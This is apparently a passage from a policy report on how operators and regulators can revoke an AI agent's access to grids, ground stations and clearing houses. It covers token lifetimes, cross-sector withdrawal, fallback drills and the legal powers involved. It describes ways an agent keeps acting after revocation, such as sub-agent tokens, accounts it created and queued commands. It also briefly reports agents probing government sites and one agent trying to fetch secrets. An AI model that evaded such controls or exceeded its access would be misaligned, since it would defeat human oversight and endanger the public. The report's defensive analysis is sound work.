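| OAuth access token | Revoke it at the issuer, or let it expire | At once if the target asks the issuer about every call, otherwise at expiry |

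Passwords and static keys usually have no end date, so the agent keeps its access until someone changes or revokes them. If 50 substations accept the same password and an engineer needs 20 minutes to change it at each, the job takes about 17 hours. The change also locks out everyone else who uses that password, which makes staff reluctant to start.

Certificates expire, but the expiry date may be years away. The issuing authority can cancel one early by publishing its serial number in a signed list of revoked certificates. A device that downloads the list once a day may accept a revoked certificate for most of a day, and one in an isolated substation may never receive the list. Engineers must choose what the device does when its list is out of date. Refusing every certificate locks out the human operators along with the agent, while accepting them lets the agent stay connected even though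 its certificate has been revoked.

OAuth is a standard that lets a program use a service with a temporary token instead of a password. The program typically holds an access token, which it shows with each call, and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. RFC 7009, an internet standard from 2013, defines how a program cancels a token. The program sends the token to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

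Many access tokens carry the issuer's signature, which lets the target verify them without contacting the issuer but doesn't show whether the issuer has since cancelled them. The target can check every call with the issuer instead, but this adds a delay, and the target stops working if the issuer does. RFC 7009 also assumes that the program requests the cancellation of its own token. A utility can't count on a misbehaving agent to do that, so its administrators need their own way to cancel tokens at the issuer.

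None of this ends the agent's access at a second organisation that has already let it in. In 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, approved two specifications that address this problem. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends signed messages about security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. If a contractor cancels its agent's account, it can send a "session revoked" message to the utility, whose software finds the agent's session and ends it. The recipient still chooses how to respond, and if its software only logs the message, the agent keeps working.

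Microsoft uses similar signals to cancel access early in its own cloud services, so it lets some access tokens last up to 28 hours. A signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and if one were lost, an agent could keep its access for more than a day.

### How many calls get through

Suppose an agent makes *r* calls a second, staff take *D* seconds to detect the problem, and its access token has *L* seconds left at that point. Staff immediately stop the issuer from renewing the token, but the target accepts the current one until it expires. The number of calls the agent makes after the problem begins is

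*N* = *r*(*D* + *L*).

If an AI system makes 2 calls a second and a problem takes 5 minutes to detect, the system can make up to 2 × (300 + 3,600), or 7,800, calls between the start of the problem and the expiry of a one-hour token. With a five-minute token, the maximum is 2 × (300 + 300), or 1,200 calls.

| Token | Time to detect and decide | Most time left on the token | Most calls |
|---|---|---|---|
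| One hour | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 7,800 |
| Five minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| Target asks the issuer about every call | 5 minutes | None | 600 |
| One hour | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 14,400 |
| Five minutes | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 7,800 |

These figures are maximums. If detection comes at a random moment in the token's life, half of that life is left on average. If detection takes 5 minutes, the one-hour token then allows about 4,200 calls and the five-minute token about 900.

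Short tokens help much less when people are slow to respond. OpenAI's August targets allow up to 60 minutes for the alert and the decision together. With that delay, an agent with a five-minute token could still make 7,800 calls in 65 minutes. A delay of two and a half hours, as in September, would allow 18,000 calls, not counting any made during the token's remaining life. A rate limit helps in every case. An agent limited to one call a minute could make at most 65 calls in the same 65 minutes.

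Short-lived tokens may also replace a rare security problem with more frequent outages, because agents have to renew them more often. An agent with five-minute tokens renews 288 times a day, compared with 24 for one-hour tokens. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens stops, whereas only about one in six agents with one-hour tokens would need to renew in that time.

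The formula counts only calls that the agent makes with its own token. Suppose the agent has started five sub-agents and obtained a one-hour token for each. If each sub-agent makes 2 calls a second and staff overlook them until the tokens expire, they could make another 36,000 calls. An issuer can prevent some of this by recording which token each delegated token came from, so that cancelling the original cancels the rest, and by never letting a delegated token outlive the original. Staff need to search separately for accounts that the agent has created, as they do for credentials in an audit.

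Commands that the agent has already sent are harder to stop because they no longer need its credential. A satellite may carry out a timetable for days after the upload, market software may still accept an offer for tomorrow, and a scheduled job may run every night under the scheduling program's own account. Staff have to cancel each one, and they can't cancel the satellite's timetable until their next session with it, which may be six hours away. Labelling every queued command with the identity of the agent that sent it helps staff find these commands much faster.

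### Several owners and no common switch

An agent that works with a power grid, a satellite ground station and a clearing house has an account with each of the three organisations, and each organisation can close only the account it issued. Separate credentials stop someone who steals one from getting into the other two systems, but withdrawing all of the agent's access then takes three revocations.

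Suppose the utility stops the agent 10 minutes after the problem begins and phones the station and the clearing house. The station's duty manager takes an hour to stop it, and the clearing house, which requires written confirmation, takes four hours. The agent runs for 10 minutes at the utility, 70 at the station and 250 at the clearing house. If it makes calls at the same rate at all three, the clearing house receives about 76% of the faulty calls. A faster response at the utility would reduce the total only slightly.

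Shared Signals could carry the warning within seconds, but the three organisations would first have to agree on a name for the agent, a contact who answers at night, and how much evidence justifies a suspension. They may also argue about who pays for a false alarm. A shared suspension mechanism would also create a new weakness, because anyone who could trigger it falsely could stop the agent's work in all three sectors at once.

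If only one organisation withdraws access, the agent may keep operating with only part of its information. Suppose the agent raises the collateral that a clearing house requires from a power company when the grid is strained, and lowers it when the grid recovers. If the utility withdraws the agent's access to grid data during a disturbance, the agent's last reading still shows a strained grid. It therefore keeps the collateral high long after the grid has recovered, and the power company runs short of cash for fuel. The clearing house can guard against this by rejecting requests that rely on measurements more than a few minutes old.

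It is usually safer to remove an agent's write permission in every sector before removing its read permission in any, because an agent that lost read permission first could still act on incomplete information. If the agent is leaking data, however, staff should first cut its outgoing connections and read access.

The model's supplier comes closest to being able to withdraw all access at once, because it can stop the model for all three customers. However, the credentials would stay valid, so a thief could still use them, and queued commands would still run. Stopping the model also stops the agent's useful work.

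### When withdrawal does the damage

Some changes are dangerous only when they are half finished. To move a substation's load from transformer A to transformer B without interrupting the supply, an agent first connects B and then disconnects A. If staff revoke its access between the two commands, both transformers stay connected, and a short circuit could then draw more current than the breakers can safely interrupt. Similarly, an agent at a satellite ground station might lose access after sending the command to turn on a heater but before sending the one to turn it off.

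If a gateway receives the whole plan before the first command, it can prevent a change from being left unfinished when staff withdraw the agent's access. The gateway finishes the change or reverses it without the agent. Someone has to decide in advance which is safer at each stage, and if the plan is wrong, finishing it may be the worse choice.

Staff may also be out of practice, as CISA and its partners warn. Aviation research suggests that people lose some skills faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as tracking their position without a map display. Control room operators might similarly remember how to open a breaker but need longer to work out which one to open.

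Budzyń and colleagues reported similar evidence in 2025 from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the aid was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or different patients may explain part of the decline.

Even well-practised staff may be too few to cover for a withdrawn agent. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 maintenance requests a day, and the remaining planners can handle 200. After a five-day withdrawal, 4,000 requests are waiting. If the restored agent can handle 200 extra requests a day, it needs another 20 days to clear the backlog. A utility that has dismissed most of its planners can still revoke the agent's credential, but it will take longer to decide to do so.

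### Safe fallback and drills

CISA and its partners advise operators to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting performance thresholds in advance, so that staff return to the non-AI system when the AI's output falls below them. Existing safety and incident plans should be updated with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Contracts with equipment vendors should specify when AI features can be switched off and give the operator control over switching them off.

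Holding the last safe state is the quickest fallback. A voltage controller keeps its set-point, a ground station keeps its approved schedule, and a clearing house keeps its collateral requirements. The agent may have caused the problem by changing these settings, so the operator needs a record of the last ones that a person or an independent check approved. Holding works only for a limited time, because a set-point that suits the afternoon may be wrong by the evening peak.

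Conventional automation can run for longer. It follows fixed rules and probably performs worse than the agent on an ordinary day, but engineers know its limits. It has to stay installed, be maintained and work without the agent's data. If the old scheduling program now uses the agent's demand forecast, it fails when the agent does.

Manual control is the last resort and needs the most people. It worked for the Ukrainian utilities in 2015, but an operator should count how many sites its crews can reach in a shift before relying on manual control.

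A plan that nobody has tried is weak evidence that any of these fallbacks works. In a drill, staff disable the agent's real credential at a quiet time and measure:

- how long the target systems go on accepting calls;
- which queued commands and scheduled jobs still run;
- how long it takes the staff to take over;
- how much work they finish compared with a normal shift.

The operator can begin with five-minute drills without the agent and work up to a full shift. If it has six crews and holds one drill a month, each crew practises twice a year. Crews also need simulator exercises in which the agent becomes unavailable during an emergency. At least one exercise should include the other sectors, at a minimum to check that the phone numbers are right.

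### Suppliers that withdrew their models in 2026

An operator may also lose an agent because of someone else's decision. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

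The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. There seems to be no public record of what customers lost. The losses were probably small, since the company's older models kept working and few organisations can have rebuilt important work around a model in three days. The same order might have done far more damage if it had come a year later. The law firm Steptoe concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

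Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic added to block the technique that had worried the government. The filter stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before and passes them to an older model. An infrastructure operator would have to test its agent again before restoring write access, because the older model would now answer some of the agent's requests.

The best-documented replacement took much longer. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The order, quoted in Fortune (2026), gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. Contractors had to certify that they had stopped too, according to MeriTalk. In March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to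 start moving away from the company's products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what users lost. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through data, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. None of these accounts estimates the total cost.

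The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the order and more than a month late. The time taken is an unreliable guide to how long replacement requires, because Military Times reports that some staff delayed on purpose, either because they liked Claude or because they expected the dispute to end. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the new models can do everything the old ones did.

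Even the date of the withdrawal is uncertain. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael said in September that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* also reports that several of them described Claude as part of Maven. Some of the remaining use may have been outside Maven, but an outsider can't tell. Logs of calls to the model would be better evidence than official statements or anonymous sources.

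OpenAI's withdrawals are weaker evidence of dependence, because there seems to be no public record of customers losing service. After the September incident, the company paused training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. This was its second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The earlier pause shows how slowly access can return. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research work that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Help Net Security reports that a significant number had still not resumed by mid-August.

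Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, regardless of the dispute. A second supplier shortens an outage only if the operator has already tested and approved its model for the same work, which means paying for both. Staff also have to learn what errors the new model makes. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn expects people to check for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. An operator can look for those errors in advance by running the second model on the same inputs as the first, without write access, and having staff examine the cases where the two disagree.

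## Who can order limits, audits and withdrawal

An operator can voluntarily test a second model, keep full logs and practise a shut-off, but it may decide that these measures cost too much. A public authority's power to require them depends on the sector and the country. Grid and financial regulators can usually order the companies they supervise to restrict an agent or stop using it. The rules for ground stations are weaker in the United States and the UK, and few authorities anywhere have power over the company that supplies the AI.

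### The grid: deadlines written for people

In North America, NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system, which consists of large power plants, high-voltage lines and their control centres. The standards become mandatory in the US once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's regional bodies audit utilities, can fine them, and can direct them to act at once if the grid is in danger. State commissions regulate most local distribution.

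One of the standards, CIP-004, sets deadlines for removing access to the more important control systems:

| Event | What the utility must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaves the company | Remove remote login and unescorted entry to sites | 24 hours |
| Someone changes jobs | Remove access the new job doesn't need | End of the day after the utility decides it is unnecessary |
| Someone with access to the most critical systems leaves | Revoke the person's remaining accounts and change shared passwords the person knew | 30 days |

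Each deadline starts when a person leaves or transfers. If a utility replaces its AI agent with another vendor's, no person has done either, so on a plain reading none of these deadlines applies to the old agent's account. CIP-004 also requires a review of account privileges at least every 15 months. Reviewers should find the account then, but possibly more than a year after the replacement.

CIP-005 comes closer to requiring a shut-off for agents, because utilities must be able to detect and disable a vendor's active remote connections, including connections between machines. This helps with an agent that a vendor runs remotely, but not with one that the utility runs itself. CIP-007 requires utilities to log sign-ins and keep the logs for 90 days, but it doesn't require a record of what an agent read before it acted.

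The standards attach most duties to individual devices, so they fit cloud services poorly. A device is generally covered if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that switches breakers might meet that test, while one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. If the model runs in a supplier's data centre, the utility may be unable to document the machines as the standards require. NERC began a project on third-party cloud services in 2023.

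The US Secretary of Energy can order emergency measures after the President declares a grid security emergency. The legal definition of such an emergency covers deliberate attacks and geomagnetic storms, so it may not cover an AI agent's error when no attacker is involved.

### Finance: direct power over some suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, clearing houses and other financial companies since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must give them rights including audit, inspection and termination, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). A clearing house that rents an AI agent therefore needs a contract that lets it inspect the supplier and end the agreement. In July 2026, EU financial supervisors published their expectations for managing the risks of frontier AI, but these expectations created no new legal duties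 for suppliers.

Supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They use financial companies' registers of technology contracts to assess how much the sector relies on the supplier and how easily customers could replace it (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). They can then inspect the supplier and recommend changes. If serious problems persist, national authorities may require financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service, according to PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA*. This power applies only to financial customers, so a utility could keep using the same agent.

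As of 2 December 2026, none of the 19 companies on the list was a pure AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. The list does include Google Cloud and Microsoft, which also supply AI models. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable. Because the assessment starts from existing contracts, a supplier will normally be widely used before supervisors have direct power over it.

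The UK has a similar regime for critical third parties. The Treasury had designated nine by 17 November 2026 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). They include the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no specialist AI developer. Three financial regulators can gather information from these suppliers and make and enforce rules for them, but only for the systemic services they provide to finance (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the first four designations, the committee said that specific AI firms might also need to be designated (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties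 Regime*, 2026).

### Ground stations

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and space is not one of them. A ground station operator may still fall under the communications sector or, through military contracts, the defence sector. The Federal Communications Commission licenses its transmitters, but a radio licence mainly covers frequencies and interference, not which software may log in to the antenna controls.

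The EU's main cyber security directive, NIS2, covers operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services. The UK's equivalent regulations do not cover space, according to Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. British operators need licences to use radio and operate satellites, so the licensing authorities have some influence over them.

The proposed EU Space Act would set common rules on safety, security and sustainability. On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee backed it by 72 votes to one. The committee wants to put space cyber security under NIS2 instead of creating a separate regime, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that Parliament still has to negotiate the final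 text with the member states.

### Laws that cover several sectors

Under NIS2, national authorities can order a security audit of an energy company or ground station operator, demand evidence from it and issue binding instructions, which could require it to remove an agent's write permission. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Financial companies mostly follow DORA instead, and a country may have a different authority supervise each sector.

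The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers disruptions of all kinds, such as floods and sabotage. It requires governments to consider how sectors depend on one another when they assess national risks. These assessments are a good place to look for cascading failures, but because they cover whole sectors, they won't show that one AI agent holds accounts at three companies. Most of the directive's duties for individual companies don't apply to banks and clearing houses.

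The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers outside finance too. It would also regulate companies that remotely control consumer appliances with a total load of 300 MW or more, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). A company whose AI agent schedules car chargers could therefore come under the energy regulator even if it owns no power plant. Regulators could designate a supplier as critical only if it directly supplies a regulated company. It is unclear whether a model's developer would qualify if a utility rents the model through a cloud company.

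In October, the British government tabled an amendment that would let it gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Bill is not yet law. The House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

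### Would a read-only assistant be a safety component?

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Clearing houses and ground stations are not on the list, so only the grid is clearly covered. Under an amendment passed this year, the duties for these uses apply from 2 December 2027.

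Suppliers will then have to build in logging and human oversight. Operators will have to keep the logs for at least six months and suspend a system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. If a high-risk system seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier will have to report it within two days of finding out. National authorities can order the supplier to correct the system or withdraw it from the market.

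A read-only assistant can count as a safety component under the EU AI Act, because the definition doesn't depend on permissions. The act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Its explanatory text gives the example of monitoring water pressure, which needs only read access. An assistant that warns operators before a power line overheats would therefore probably qualify, while one that summarises maintenance notes probably would not.

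An assistant that checks maintenance requests for conflicts is harder to classify. If it misses a conflict, operators might approve two outages that black out a district, but a separate study of the grid would normally catch the mistake. The act also exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare material for a human decision. The supplier decides whether its system qualifies for this exemption and has to document the decision. If a utility turns a general-purpose assistant into a safety component, the utility takes on the supplier's duties.

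The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, whatever sector their customers work in. Since August 2026, it has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. This is the closest the EU has to a single power to cut off a model across all sectors, but the Commission could hardly justify withdrawing a model from every customer because of a fault at one utility.

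### The United States: voluntary guidance and delayed reporting

No single US authority can limit AI agents across all critical infrastructure. A DHS framework from November 2024 was voluntary, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS unveils new framework for the safe and secure deployment of AI*, and so is the later guidance from CISA and its partners. Further voluntary guidance, on responding to AI incidents, is being prepared. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop found that revoking agents' credentials needs more work, and called for stronger contract terms on incident notification.

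Reporting cyber incidents to CISA remains voluntary for most companies until the final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) takes effect, probably in early 2027. Companies will then have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

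CIRCIA will allow CISA to demand information, by subpoena if necessary, but not to restrict or remove an agent. Its reporting requirement may also miss some incidents caused by agents. A reportable incident is one that jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). If an agent blacks out a district using a credential and permission the utility gave it, the utility could argue that the agent had lawful authority and that the incident is not reportable.

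On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The government announced no decision or timetable, and its statement did not specify whether reporting would be voluntary, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

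The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatory companies supply AI and chips, and the accord does not cover the utilities or clearing houses that give agents their credentials.

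### One agent, three authorities

Suppose a utility, a ground station operator and a clearing house in one country all use the same supplier's agent. The table shows who could act on each part, which depends on the country.

| Part | EU member state | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility's agent | NIS2 authority; AI Act authority from December 2027 if it is a safety component | Ofgem and the energy department | NERC and FERC for the bulk grid; state commission for local lines |
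| Ground station's agent | NIS2 authority | Licensing bodies, with limited powers over access | Licensing bodies, with limited powers over access |
| Clearing house's agent | Financial supervisor under DORA | Bank of England | SEC or the futures regulator, the CFTC |
| AI supplier | European Commission, for the model; DORA supervisors after designation | Financial regulators after designation; others if the Bill passes | No general power to limit or audit it |
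| Connections among all three | No single authority | No single authority | No single authority |

In the EU version of the case, suppose that one morning a faulty model update makes the agent lower the voltage in one district for ten minutes, lose one satellite session and delay some payments by half an hour. Each company corrects the mistake. If none of the three incidents is serious enough to require a report, no authority learns of any of them. The supplier might notice the pattern, but it has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

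Suppose the payments are a day late, and the clearing house has to report the incident. Its supervisor can order it to stop using the agent, but the order doesn't bind the utility. The supervisor may not know that the utility uses the agent, because DORA's registers list only financial companies' contracts. To find out, it would have to ask the supplier or the energy authority, and both authorities may be unaware of the ground station.

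A government can sometimes act quickly through the supplier. In June, a US order led Anthropic to shut off two models. A similar order would stop the agent at all three companies at once but would not cancel the agent's credentials.

### A cross-sector authority or sector regulators

The argument for a cross-sector authority is that somebody has to be able to see all three incidents. Voluntary reporting has a poor record. According to CNA, OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed incidents with their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. An authority with a legal right to information could keep a register of agents with write access in more than one sector and provide a single contact for urgent warnings.

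Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, argues that near misses are the best early warning and that the British Bill leaves their reporting voluntary. One of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. He also objects that you "can't lose oversight you never had". The government has said it will look at how to identify and report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026).

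The main argument for sector regulators is that they know their sectors. A grid regulator knows why staff should not revoke an agent's access between two switching commands, and a financial regulator knows which payments others are waiting for. A general AI authority could easily give an order that is sensible in one sector and harmful in another. Its register of agents would also be a target for attackers.

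New powers may also be too broad. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises the British amendment because it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows how hard it is to add a cross-sector rule to existing ones. Critics say the 2024 draft rule, which would have covered an estimated 300,000 organisations, conflicts with dozens of sector rules on reporting. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said Congress had wanted it to be the single reporting rule rather than an additional one, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). A new AI authority could require control rooms to file yet another report during an emergency, unless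 one report satisfied every regulator.

The case for a central body is strongest for collecting information, because no sector regulator can find a pattern that lies mostly outside its sector. Sector regulators have the better claim to decide what an operator should do next. A government could therefore create a small body to keep the register, receive short incident reports and alert the regulators concerned, while leaving the power to give orders with the sector regulators.

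That arrangement would still be slow if the regulators disagreed. If the energy authority acted within an hour and the financial one took a day, the agent could keep making payments for another 23 hours. The central body could have the power to suspend an agent's write permissions in every sector for a few hours, but only if each operator had shown in drills that it could manage without the agent. Otherwise, the suspension might do more damage than the fault.

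The British government has not committed to a statutory AI oversight body, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that the prime minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The committee could make ministers compare what their regulators know, but a utility would still take orders from the energy regulator.
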